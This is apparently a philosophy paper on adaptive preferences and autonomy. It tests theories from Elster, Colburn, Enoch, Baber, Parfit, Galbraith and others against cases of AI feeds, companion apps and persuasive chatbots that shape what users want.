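The paper proposes holding an AI system to standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them. This is not a theory of welfare. Such a standard could forbid a companion app to discourage its users from seeing friends without anyone having to decide whether a particular user's want is bad for them. That is a practical advantage, but it also means that the paper supports distrusting preferences as a target without supporting the claim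 that the resulting wants are adaptive.

### The need for a theory of the good

Anyone who uses Khader's definition has to say what basic flourishing is, and the preference-satisfaction view was attractive partly because it avoided that task. Khader keeps the idea vague and minimal, and lets aid workers and the people they hope to help fill it in together. This works if people generally want to flourish. She admits that some do not, and that they are the difficult cases for her theory.

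A minimal standard is also limited in that it covers the viewer whose health is failing for lack of sleep, but not the one who sleeps well and has wasted every evening for a year. Many complaints about feeds are presumably of the second kind, which Khader's definition was not designed to address.

The best reply to the objection is that critics also need a theory of the good. Begon recounts Nussbaum's example of educational videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, made to show women more of their options. Most people would call the resulting wants progress, but not if the videos had taught the women to hide indoors all day. Both sets of videos would have cultivated wants, so anyone who approves of only one set is relying on some view of what is good for people. So is anyone who judges SEWA's videos differently from the feed viewer's.

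Nussbaum's account also faces a charge of circularity. People with reliable preferences help to draw up its list of central capabilities, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list. Begon avoids this by requiring that people have had the capabilities, not that they value them. On this approach, if enough AI users who had known close friendship still thought a life without it could be flourishing, capability theorists would have to consider taking human friendship off the list.

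### The worry that any harmful taste would count

Many people want things that are bad for them, so a definition that called all such wants adaptive would be too broad to be useful. Khader's definition avoids this by requiring that a preference both conflict with basic flourishing and develop under bad conditions. An extreme athlete's taste for the sport conflicts with basic flourishing but isn't adaptive, because it developed under good conditions. Nor is an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango, which developed under bad conditions but does her no harm.

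The reply is good for the cases Khader had in mind, but for AI it depends on a good account of what makes conditions bad. If that account uses an independent measure, such as missing capabilities, the definition includes the user who grew up with an AI companion and excludes the adult who merely watches too much. Without an independent measure, calling a desire adaptive would add nothing to calling it harmful, which is close to the philosopher Dale Dorsey's complaint that the category explains nothing.

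### Before and after the change

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) questions whether an adaptive preference has to be bad for the person who has it. Some experiences transform people so deeply that they change what is good for them. After such a change, what someone adaptively prefers may be better for them than the alternative. Yet before the change, a different transformation might have been better for them. The preference is then good for them when judged from after the change, but bad when judged from before it. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being, so Khader's supporters cannot avoid the problem just by choosing another theory.

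Suppose the companion user has had the same companion for fifteen years. Their habits, humour and idea of a good evening have formed around it, and an evening with other people might now be a strain with little reward. The companion may now be the better option for this person, though they may have done better to join a walking club fifteen years earlier.

The best response is to accept both judgments and apply them to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to offer a companion app to people who have never used one should consider what else those people might become, while someone deciding whether to shut the app down has to consider the users as they are now. But this response creates a problem for the welfare view. If the fifteen-year user is content and the companion is now good for them, their satisfaction does track their present welfare, though it doesn't track how their life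 compares with the one they might have had.

Begon discusses a similar case, in which a woman gave up her dream of becoming a scientist only because a sexist teacher had undermined her. Years later she may gain nothing by returning to science. If she now sees more value in philosophy and can explain why, Begon holds that her preference is no longer well-being adaptive, however it began. By that standard, the fifteen-year user would need a reason for preferring the companion, and that reason would have to still convince them once they knew how the preference arose.

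## The view that it extends when the influence is hidden or unjust

Begon's standard for judging the fifteen-year companion user draws on Colburn, who thinks a want can be suspect because of its history even if it does the person no harm. If he is right, a want can be suspect even when nothing is out of the person's reach, and we can judge it without settling what human flourishing consists of.

### What Elster left undefined

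Elster thinks that sour grapes undermine the fox's autonomy, but Colburn points out that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster considers several definitions, such as having deliberately chosen one's desires, and rejects them all. He then treats autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the desires that formed in a bad way. This is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is to tell which ways are bad. It also doesn't help us decide whether recommendation algorithms shape desires in a bad way.

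Gerald Dworkin's well-known definition of autonomy might have filled the gap. Building on Harry Frankfurt's work, the philosopher held that autonomous people can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of what they want to want. Colburn rejects this definition because of an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. On Dworkin's definition she should get rid of her reluctance, yet the reluctance seems more her own than the wish does. Similarly, someone who uses an AI companion might still sometimes miss their friends and be ashamed of it, and it is not obvious that they should try to stop missing them.

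Colburn defines autonomy as "deciding for oneself what is valuable" and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement and independence. A person endorses something if they would judge it valuable on reflection, whether or not they ever reflect. Colburn imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who works on a cure for cancer without ever weighing the two careers against each other. She meets the endorsement condition if she could explain her choice when asked. Independence means that a person's reflection is, or would be, free of influences that stop the decision from being theirs.

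The feed viewer, the persuaded voter and the companion user would all endorse their desires. Endorsement therefore does little to distinguish the AI cases, and how to classify them depends almost entirely on independence.

### Covert influence

Nobody is free from all influence, so independence cannot require that. Dworkin listed some influences that destroy independence, including hypnosis and subliminal messages, but admitted he had no general account of what they had in common. Colburn answers that they are covert. An influence is covert if it explains a person's desire only as long as the person is unaware of the influence.

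His clearest example comes from a 1987 paper on advertising by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream during a film, and in the interval people want ice-cream. If someone asked them why, they would say that ice-cream is nice. An observer who knew about the frames would explain the desire without mentioning how nice ice-cream is. The cinema-goers cannot accept that explanation and keep the desire unchanged, because nobody sincerely thinks that flashed pictures are their only reason for wanting something.

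A person's own explanation of what they want usually overlaps with an observer's. If someone plays the harp because they think it worthwhile, an observer will give much the same explanation. But when a cult has brainwashed someone, the observer ignores the convert's story about discovering the truth. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because the person's own view of what is valuable no longer helps explain what they want.

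The fox fits this pattern. He says he does not want the grapes because they are sour, while an observer says it is because he cannot reach them. If he realised that he thought them sour only because he could not reach them, he could no longer give their sourness as his reason. Character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what they are doing. Colburn allows that someone who had failed to change their own wants might knowingly let an expert use covert techniques on them. Someone who installs an app hoping it will somehow make them enjoy running could be doing the same.

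The ice-cream example takes the account well beyond scarcity, since the cinema-goers could buy ice-cream all along and the frames created their desire for it. Colburn shows that the fox and the cinema-goers have the same problem, but not, strictly, that the cinema-goers have an adaptive preference. He reserves that term for wants explained by what a person believes they cannot have, and treats those as one kind of covertly influenced want. Whether to use the term for both cases depends on whether one thinks that problem was the reason for having the concept.

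### The disclosure test

Colburn's definition suggests a test for AI-cultivated desires: if the person knew about the influence, would it still explain the want?

An influence can be covert even if the desire it produced would survive disclosure. Crisp points out that cinema-goers who learn about the frames may go on wanting ice-cream. Some will find other reasons for wanting it, and others will disown the desire but still have the craving. In both cases the frames no longer explain a sincere preference, so the influence was covert. A company therefore could not clear itself just by showing that users carried on as usual once it had told them everything.

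The influence on the feed viewer as first described is probably not covert. Months of watching gave them a taste for short videos, and they can say so without embarrassment, as people do about having learned to like olives. Suppose instead that the viewer opens the app every night because their friends always seem to be there, but the company is sending alerts about old posts at the hours when this viewer tends to be lonely. The viewer would attribute the habit to their friends, while an observer would attribute it to the timing of the alerts. Once the viewer knew about the timing, they could no longer mistake the alerts for company, so this influence is covert.

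The companion user might say that they lost interest in human friends because people are tiresome. Perhaps their friends are no more tiresome than before, and only seem so after months with a companion that never disagrees. This is very close to Colburn's analysis of the fox, because the user could not go on citing how tiresome people are if they realised that the companion was their only reason for thinking so. It is probably the best case for extending the concept on this view, since the user's opinion of people has the same fault as the fox's opinion of the grapes, although nothing is out of reach. Another user of the same app might say that constant agreement has spoiled them for human company and that they like it that way. That user knows about the influence, and it still explains what they want.

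The case of the persuaded voter also has two versions. In one, the chatbot gives accurate arguments for the policy. The voter explains their view by repeating those arguments, an observer gives the same explanation, and learning how the chatbot produced them makes no difference. In the other, the company has a hidden profile showing that the voter is afraid of burglary, and the chatbot brings up burglary in every answer about a housing policy. The voter believes they support the policy on its merits. If they found out about the profile, they could no longer assume that any informed source would have talked about burglary so much.

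Colburn's account does not clearly settle a mixed version of the case. Suppose there are ten accurate arguments for the policy and the company uses the profile to pick the one most likely to persuade this voter. The argument is part of why the voter supports the policy, so the voter's own explanation still holds but is incomplete. One reasonable question is whether a voter who learned how the company picked the argument would want to hear what it had left out before deciding.

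Feeds, conversations and tailored companions can all involve either kind of influence, so knowing which of them produced a desire is not enough to tell whether the desire is suspect.

### Wants shaped by injustice

The philosopher David Enoch also looks at a want's history, but for injustice rather than concealment. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) starts from the fact that consent matters a great deal, but oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression. His main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, and may also want to be someone who wants it. Enoch thinks this complete harmony among her desires may show only how deep the oppression goes, so examining her attitudes will not reveal the problem.

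He does not think the problem is what she wants, either. Another woman who made the same sacrifice out of love, where no custom demanded it, could be choosing autonomously. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not really be that person's own.

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the right way. The fox in Aesop's fable has no such problem, because nobody owed him the grapes. But suppose he was entitled to them and could reach them, and Aesop took them away for the sake of his story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be autonomous.

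The phrase "in the right way" is there because of cases like that of a kidnapping victim who is locked up for years in a room with a piano and little else, and comes to love playing. The kidnapping helped bring about this love, but its injustice seems incidental. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly what separates the pianist from the hungry woman, and relies on our recognising odd cases when we see them. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

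Colburn and Enoch will often agree, but not always. The ordinary fox has a covert preference that no injustice produced, and so do the cinema-goers, unless the cinema wronged them in some further way. An unjust state might also keep the resigned worker out of school, after which he deliberately talks himself out of wanting to go. That change would not be covert, but Enoch would still have grounds to doubt that the preference was fully the worker's own.

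We usually let people make their own mistakes, partly because the choices are theirs. Enoch thinks this reason weakens, and may disappear, when injustice shaped the choice. He does not take this as a reason to interfere, and there may still be reasons not to, since interventions have drawbacks and often fail, and outsiders rarely know enough about where a preference came from. He also sets aside people who are just choosing the best of some bad options, like the night worker who has only a chatbot for company. Taking away the chatbot would leave the worker worse off.

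### What the injustice would be

Enoch says that the injustice cannot be the same violation of autonomy that it is meant to explain, because the account would then be circular. He therefore cannot appeal to the obvious complaint against an AI company, that it shaped people's wants without their permission. There has to be some other wrong, which could be an earlier violation of the person's autonomy.

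Deception is the clearest candidate. In one of Enoch's examples, someone lies to a music lover about her prospects as a musician, and she comes to prefer philosophy as a result. Enoch doubts that her consent to give away her instruments has full force. A companion app would wrong a user in a similar way if it falsely told them that their friends no longer cared about them.

Another candidate is taking personal data without permission. If a company uses stolen listening data to introduce someone to jazz, their love of jazz is like the kidnapped pianist's love of the piano, because the injustice is largely incidental to it. But if the company uses a stolen record of the voter's fears to frighten them into supporting a policy, the injustice is much less incidental, because the company is exploiting what the voter was entitled to keep private.

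Someone other than the company may also have committed the injustice. Suppose a user of an AI companion gave up on people after years of racist abuse from neighbours. Enoch thinks consent can be defective whether or not the person relying on it did the wrong. On his account, this user's preference for the companion may lack autonomy even if the company has treated them impeccably, while the preference of another user of the same app who simply finds people tiring has no such defect. That seems right about the two users, but it means that a preference can be shown to be suspect without giving anyone a complaint against the company.

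The ordinary feed viewer is the hardest to include. An adult who knew what the app was like, was not lied to, and agreed to the data collection has not obviously suffered an injustice. One could argue that designing a product for compulsive use wrongs its users. This claim is fairly plausible for products aimed at children, but it needs separate support.

Enoch's account also faces more general objections. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) describes a gay man in a homophobic society who prizes his self-sufficiency. He cannot overcome the oppression alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over time comes to prefer collective action even to succeeding on his own. Oppression shaped this preference, but it would be strange to say that the preference is not really his. Enoch might answer that the man has since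 made the preference his own, which Enoch thinks people can do by knowingly endorsing a preference that began badly.

Pettigrew also objects that whether a system is unjust depends partly on whether the people in it get what they want. Satisfying a want should not count in the system's favour if the want is adaptive in the bad way, but according to Enoch, whether it is adaptive in that way depends on whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a system designed to produce the very preferences it then satisfies. His example is a society that brings women up to care for others and then gives them caring roles, but an engagement-optimized feed could also fit the description. He worries that there may be no fact about whether such a system is unjust, so more investigation would not help.

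This objection applies only if nothing else is wrong with the system. Lying to users or stealing their data is unjust even if they end up satisfied. Enoch's account therefore works well for AI products that involve some separate wrong, but badly for a feed that only satisfies the wants it has created. Many critics of feeds are presumably most worried about that case.

Pettigrew has since suggested looking more closely at how the unjust pressure worked. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child leads Holt to see play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, as a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have another child, the consent is fully effective, because the new preference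 came from paying attention to parenting itself. He contrasts Holt with someone who offers a guest an ornament after becoming self-denying because their family punished them for ever wanting anything, which left them little room to make up their own mind.

The companion user could claim to be like Holt, having spent a long time with the companion and found things to value in it. But Pettigrew also says people need resources for making up their minds, including access to other ways of thinking, and a companion that agrees with everything offers none. The feed viewer's claim is even weaker if the app replaces each video before the viewer has time to think about it.

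### Whether the powerful can do this on purpose

In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) describes a third dimension of power, which is securing compliance with domination by shaping what people believe and desire. Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately produce resignation this way. On his account, nobody else gave the fox the drive that changes its mind. People's resignation may be very convenient for their rulers, but that does not show that the rulers caused it.

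Elster made a related complaint about the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's claim that elites maintain their status through "unconscious strategies". Lukes reports that Elster found this explanation suspect, and largely agrees with him. But Lukes does not think domination requires a plan. It can work better if it is invisible, for example when people think an arrangement is natural when it could have been different, or are mistaken about where their desires came from. He describes what remains of the Marxist idea of false consciousness as a "power to mislead", which also includes censorship and disinformation.

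The two positions are easier to combine than they look. In *Power over the Minds of Others*, Baumann and Cramer point out that preferences develop in response to surroundings, as a taste for skiing does in the mountains. Someone who controls another person's surroundings can therefore influence what that person wants, by limiting their options or controlling what they know about those options. Elster can be right that nobody gave the fox his drive, even if someone else can trigger it by moving the grapes out of reach.

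Baumann and Cramer describe other ways to influence preferences, and AI products could plausibly use all of them. One is through a person's emotions or lack of self-confidence, which is how cult leaders often succeed. Another is through the ideas people use to interpret themselves. Until they are asked, someone who goes to the theatre may not have settled whether they want to see the lead actor or just want company, and a chatbot that suggested an answer might help to make it true. A third way is to change people's views about what they ought to want. Baumann and Cramer count such influence as power only if the parties are unequal and the stronger one bypasses the other's free and rational consent.

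A company can profit from a want it did not intend to create. It may simply keep whichever product changes increase return visits. If one of those changes works by making users less interested in their friends, the company's staff may not know. Elster's objection to explaining wants by who benefits from them would not apply here, because the company measures the benefit and adjusts the product accordingly. On Lukes's view, the company could have power over its users' desires without planning to change them. But profit alone is not evidence of such power, since bakers profit from a desire for bread that they did not create.

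Lukes originally proposed to show that such power works against people's interests by looking at what they choose when they are relatively free of it. His critic Benton asked how we could know that enough of the power had gone, or that someone else's power had not replaced it. AI research faces this difficulty in practice. Someone who deletes a video app for a month may spend the month on a different one, and what they want afterwards would then be weak evidence of what they want when left alone.

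### Influences that people don't notice, and influences that they do

The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that nearly all our wants come from outside us, and Enoch thinks causes we are unaware of may partly shape every preference we have. Colburn does not have to call all these wants suspect, because he counts an unknown influence as covert only if it would stop explaining the want once the person knew about it. Most people who discovered that they liked a song because their mother used to hum it would happily give that as the reason.

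This reply requires predicting what would happen if people knew, and such predictions are often guesses. Another of Crisp's examples is Pongo Peach, an imaginary cosmetics brand whose advertisements play on an unconscious desire for adventure. He thinks that openly telling adventurous people to buy the brand would be laughable and would not work. He may be right, but plenty of people know that perfume advertisements sell a fantasy and buy the perfume anyway. It is just as hard to predict how users of AI companions would react if they learned that the company had tuned the companion's affectionate goodbyes to keep them talking. They already respond to the companion knowing that it is a program, much as people cry at films they know are fiction.

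People may also see an influence clearly and go along with it. Lukes quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo's observation that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often understand the cultural pressures on them very well, and know that their happiness or income may depend on complying. A teenager may likewise know that a company designed its app to hold their attention, and keep using it because all their friends do.

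Compulsive designs are a more serious problem for the disclosure test. A gambler can understand exactly how a slot machine works and still feel its pull. If a feed has the same kind of pull, its influence explains the viewer's want whether or not the viewer knows about it, so the influence is not covert. The test would then miss some of the strongest influences. Colburn leaves room for this, since he claims only that covert influence is enough to destroy independence, not that it is the only thing that can. A craving that the viewer disowns also fails Colburn's endorsement condition. But if the viewer knows about the pull, feels it and approves of it, Colburn would have to name some further threat to independence in order to object to the want.

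Companies could also reply that they hide nothing, because apps often announce that their recommendations are personalized, and many users welcome the personalization. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, argue that recommender systems may limit autonomy by manipulating and deceiving people, reshaping their identities, and affecting their knowledge and critical thinking. But they also think these systems can help people cope with an otherwise overwhelming amount of choice.

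A general announcement does not pass the disclosure test. If the cinema had put up a sign saying that its films might contain advertising, the audience would still not have known why they wanted ice-cream. Similarly, a viewer can know that a feed is personalized without knowing that the company times its alerts for when the viewer is lonely. The company would have to disclose the specific influence that explains the want. If the alerts then stopped working, that would be good evidence that they had been covert. If they worked just as well, the objection to them would have to be that they were unjust or harmed the viewer.

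## The view that other concepts explain more

One can object that a company's alerts wronged the viewer or made them lose sleep without calling anything an adaptive preference. Some philosophers think the same is true in the cases of the resigned worker and the village women, and doubt that the concept is much use even for poverty. Elster already listed addiction and manipulation separately, and other concepts were designed for wants that a supplier creates. Some of these describe the feed viewer better than the fable of the fox and the grapes does.

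### Whether adaptation explains anything

Philosophers often treat adaptive preferences as exceptions to the rule that people's preferences matter, and revise their theories of welfare or justice to handle them. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2017) thinks this is a mistake. He argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

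The problem must then be explained by a principle that could also apply to preferences that never adapted to anything. Suppose the resigned worker has a neighbour who is just as uninterested in schooling. The worker lost interest because there was no school, while the neighbour grew up near a good one in a family that laughed at books. If going without an education is equally bad for both, a principle about the value of education explains what is wrong, and the worker's history adds nothing to the explanation. If the trouble is that neither man knows what schooling is like, a principle about information explains it. Dorsey's thesis is compatible with either principle, and with Enoch's appeal to injustice.

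This view is more convincing as a claim about what makes someone's life go badly than as a claim about evidence. Sen's complaint was that a deprived person's contentment is weak evidence of how they are doing, and here it does matter how the contentment came about. If the worker would have been content with whatever he had, his contentment is no evidence about what he has. The neighbour may be wrong about schooling, but he at least had a school to consider when he formed his opinion. Adaptation can therefore be a reason to discount what people say about their lives even if it never makes those lives worse.

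On Dorsey's view, we would not need to settle whether a want in the AI cases is really adaptive. We would ask directly whether the viewer is worse off, misinformed or wronged. But the point about evidence still applies. If a feed could have given this viewer a taste for almost anything, their taste for short videos is poor evidence that short videos are worth their time, whether or not any alternatives were unavailable.

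### Whether deprived people prefer their condition

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defends the preference-satisfaction view and thinks that most of the people in the standard examples of adaptive preferences never changed their preferences.

Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. A preference always compares two things, but someone can desire a thing without comparing it to anything else. The critics, Baber says, think of desire as a felt craving. To prefer clean water to dirty water is to be disposed to choose it, given the relevant information and time to think. People can have such a disposition without craving anything, and even without knowing they have it. Baber gives the example of a student who takes Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if they had heard of it. She also describes her own dieting. She no longer craves bread and cheese,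 but she would go back to them at once if they did not make her gain weight.

On this account the fox preferred the grapes all along, since he jumps for them as soon as they come within reach. Baber ranks his options as follows:

1. Grapes, and no frustration
2. No grapes, and no frustration
3. No grapes, and frustration

When the fox persuades himself that he does not want the grapes, he moves from the third option to the second, which is the best he can do. Giving him the grapes would move him to the first. The preference-satisfaction view therefore implies that he would be better off with them, contrary to what its critics claimed.

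Baber says the same about the women Nussbaum interviewed. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband because she reasonably believed that she would otherwise have to sleep on the street. She had never preferred being beaten, and she left once she knew that her own family would, contrary to custom, take her back. Another, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln for very low pay and did not waste energy resenting it, but Baber thinks she would have eagerly taken a better job. The government programme in Andhra Pradesh taught the women there that improvement was possible, and they then demanded what they had preferred from the start.

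Baber complains that Nussbaum is speculating about what went on in Jayamma's mind. But Baber's own account relies on a guess about what the village women would have said if asked earlier whether they liked dirty water. The guess is plausible, but their choice of the better option when it appeared does not confirm it, because they would have made the same choice if the programme had changed their preferences.

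Baber's survey evidence is similarly ambiguous. The share of Nigerian women who said that a husband may sometimes beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suspects that many women thought the question was about the local rules, and that education and wealth later showed them that other people live by different ones. She may be right about some of them, but the figures fit equally well with women coming to reject the rules.

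Baber accepts that preferences sometimes adapt. Her example is a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which hostages grew attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike the fox, the hostages did not take a better option when one appeared. Baber thinks such cases are rare. She has also argued that people who grow to like bad conditions are usually better off getting what they have come to want. She thinks they are badly off because they can't get something they would like even more.

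The companion user looks more like the hostages than the fox, because human friends are available and the user does not want them. So adaptive preference, a concept that Baber thinks barely applies to poor women, may apply rather well to a comfortably off person with a chatbot. This case is also harder for Baber's view. She can say that the village women would be better off with clean water because they preferred it all along, but that explanation doesn't work for a user whose preference has really changed. Unless the user is missing some relevant information, she has to say that they are better off with the companion.

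If the user wrongly believes that no human being would put up with them, they are in Vasanti's position, and probably still prefer friends. Similarly, a voter who supports a policy only because the chatbot told them something false does not prefer it in Baber's sense, because they would not choose it if they knew the truth. Her account explains this case well without mentioning adaptation. It is less useful for the feed viewer, who knows what the videos are like and how much sleep they lose by watching. Someone could also use it to dismiss almost any unwelcome want by saying that the person would want something else if they knew more.

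### Wants that people approve of

The philosopher Donald Bruckner accepts that preferences adapt and thinks many of the resulting preferences are rational. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* uses an example similar to one of Bruckner's. Ann, a teenager, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons can't fix. Her parents could get her interested in painting or sport instead. If Ann comes to love painting and is glad she does, it would be strange to fault her for taking it up because she couldn't sing.

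Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person considers the preference and approves of it. If they do, it gives them a reason to act, as most preferences do. He doesn't require them to know everything about the alternatives or to reason without mistakes, because nobody could meet that standard. He admits that he has not worked out exactly how much reflection is enough.

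All three AI users as first described pass this test, since they endorse their wants. Bruckner probably would not object to hidden influence either, because in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) he argues that Colburn failed to show anything wrong with preferences that covert influences produce. If he is right, a viewer who learned about the timed alerts and still approved of wanting to watch would have no reason to give up that want.

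The obvious reply is that the same influence may have shaped the appraisal. Zinke's paper shows how this could work, although she is discussing something else. She considers the objection that we cannot satisfy people simply by changing what they want, because they also want us to leave their wants alone. She answers that one could change that higher-level preference first. Once Ann no longer minds others interfering with her ambition, they can change it without going against anything she wants.

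A companion app could do this by accident. Suppose a user thinks it is important to be a good friend. If they lost interest in their friends, they would disapprove of the change. But if months of agreeable conversation with the app first convinced them that friendship is overrated, and they then stopped calling people, they would approve of having stopped. Bruckner's test cannot detect this change, because the user's standards changed before their behaviour did.

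Bruckner could answer that everyone's standards come from somewhere, so an outside origin can't by itself discredit an appraisal. That's fair, but the reply only needs the weaker claim that approval is poor evidence when the same source produced both the desire and the standard used to judge it. The user's approval would be better evidence if it rested on something they believed before they installed the app.

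### Production that creates its own demand

Critics of advertising have long worried about wants that sellers create. The best-known version of this worry comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists defended ever higher production on the grounds that people urgently wanted more goods. Galbraith replied that this defence fails if making the goods also makes people want them.

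He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the man cannot help this, we should applaud every effort to find him shirts and squash. But suppose he bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further. He might then wonder whether to buy more goods or get rid of some of the demons.

Galbraith describes two ways production creates wants. People see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, which requires no effort from the producer. Producers also create wants deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship. A later edition of the book puts total spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion. He takes the need for persuasion as a sign that the wants are not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concludes only that, as a society gets richer, one can no longer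 assume that higher production means greater welfare, and that welfare "may be the same".

Hayek thought the argument failed completely. In *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), he agrees that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He suggests that our only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, but he denies that the others are therefore unimportant. Nobody would feel a need for novels if none existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, sometimes with the help of people who write it. If wants were unimportant whenever production created them, literature would have little value.

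Galbraith allowed that there could be a good case for satisfying a want even if its origin was frivolous or immoral. He objected only when the process that satisfies the want also creates it. DiLorenzo (2025), in *Hayek for the 21st Century*, an admiring introduction to a collection of Hayek's essays, attributes to him the broader claim that only innate needs are useful.

The literature example also counts against the narrower claim, because publishers create the taste for novels that they satisfy. Galbraith's best answer would be that literature matters because novels are worth reading, not because people want them urgently, but then he needs a theory of the good, as Khader does.

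One of Galbraith's own examples reveals another weakness. He describes a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. The number of patients doesn't justify what the doctor does, but the injured pedestrians still urgently need the beds. A want can therefore be urgent even when its supplier created it, though this doesn't show that creating the want and then satisfying it did anyone any good.

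The dependence effect fits the feed viewer much better than sour grapes does, since the recommendations helped create the appetite they now serve. Researchers have since built formal models of AI systems that affect the preferences they serve. The companion user's want for the companion may develop in the same way, although the dependence effect doesn't explain why the user stopped wanting friends. It fits the persuaded voter poorly, because the company that runs the chatbot doesn't supply the policy. A governing party that used the chatbot to create support for a policy and then claimed a mandate for it would be a closer match.

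In 1961, Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, a point that matters more now than it did then. He thought no producer could, because each is only one influence among many and its rivals pull consumers in other directions. He expected that even if a consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset that producer's influence.

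Personalised products weaken some of these safeguards. A viewer's neighbours may never see what is in the viewer's feed, so they can't easily disagree with it. The companion user has largely stopped seeing the people whose example was meant to help. But the viewer still has other apps, a job and a family, and influencing a want is very different from determining it. Hayek's concession leaves open how much influence would be enough.

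### A desire created and always satisfied

Galbraith was writing about whole economies, but the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a similar problem for a single person in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the drug you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful either, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

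Most people would refuse. Yet many versions of the preference-satisfaction view imply that they should accept. Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires about their own life, counting satisfied ones as positive and unsatisfied ones as negative, in proportion to their strength:

Welfare = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of unsatisfied desires

Parfit gives no figures, but suppose that your desire for the drug each morning has a strength of 8, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 each day. Over a year, the injections add 365 × 8 = 2,920, and the frustrated wish subtracts 365 × 2 = 730. The drug has apparently improved your life by 2,190, even though you didn't want it, don't enjoy it and would like to be cured.

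Other numbers give the same result whenever the new desire is strong, frequent and easy to satisfy, and the objection to having it is weaker. This could easily describe the feed viewer, who wants to watch every night, always can, and occasionally feels that it is a waste of time.

Parfit shows that fixing the sum by ignoring desires people would prefer not to have would exclude too much. Someone in severe pain very strongly wants to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, because without it they would not be in pain. If the desire didn't count, severe pain would not be bad for them.

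His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before the first injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. In forming both preferences, you have already taken into account how much you will want the drug each morning, so those desires don't need to be counted again. The drug therefore makes your life worse.

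Parfit's account explains a common complaint about feeds better than sour grapes can. Viewers may want the next video every time and still wish, looking back over the year, that they had spent their evenings differently, even though nothing was out of reach and they need not have deceived themselves. The account also suggests that researchers could ask people how they would like to spend their evenings over the next year, given what they know about the last one.

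It helps less with someone who has no regrets. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* illustrates this with a thought experiment adapted from one by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all of these attachments with a desire to read about science all day. He may prefer his current life before taking the pill, but afterwards he would prefer the new one. He would also be happier and more satisfied than before, even after subtracting the frustration of his old desires.

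The companion user could be in the same position, with a global preference for friends before using the app and for the companion afterwards. Parfit does discuss people who would be satisfied with whichever option they chose. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home and read *King Lear*, he thinks reading would give him the better evening. This reasoning works for one evening, but applied to companions, it would mean that a company could make its product better for people than friendship just by making them gladder to have it. That is uncomfortably close to the result that global preferences helped Parfit avoid in the drug case.

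### Satisfying wants without creating them

Another way to avoid that result is to deny that creating a satisfied want does any good. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended this view, which he called antifrustrationism, in 1998. He holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Only frustrated preferences affect the total:

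Welfare = − total strength of unsatisfied desires

In the drug example, the 2,920 for the injections disappears and the 730 for the frustrated wish remains, so the addiction makes the person worse off. The same reasoning explains what Galbraith's doctor does wrong. His patients need beds and he should provide them, but he does no good by running people over to treat them.

Fehige's view seems about right for the feed viewer. A platform would get no credit for satisfying an appetite it had created, and if the viewer also wanted to sleep, the lost sleep would count against the platform. The result for the persuaded voter is stranger. The voter gains nothing from having come to support the policy if the government adopts it, and the chatbot has made the voter worse off if the government rejects it, even if everything the chatbot said was true and the policy was good. Hayek's point about novels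 also applies to Fehige's view, which implies that giving someone a taste for Jane Austen does nothing for them in itself. A defender could say that the taste helps to satisfy a desire the reader already had, such as a desire for pleasant evenings, but then the same may be true of a taste for short videos.

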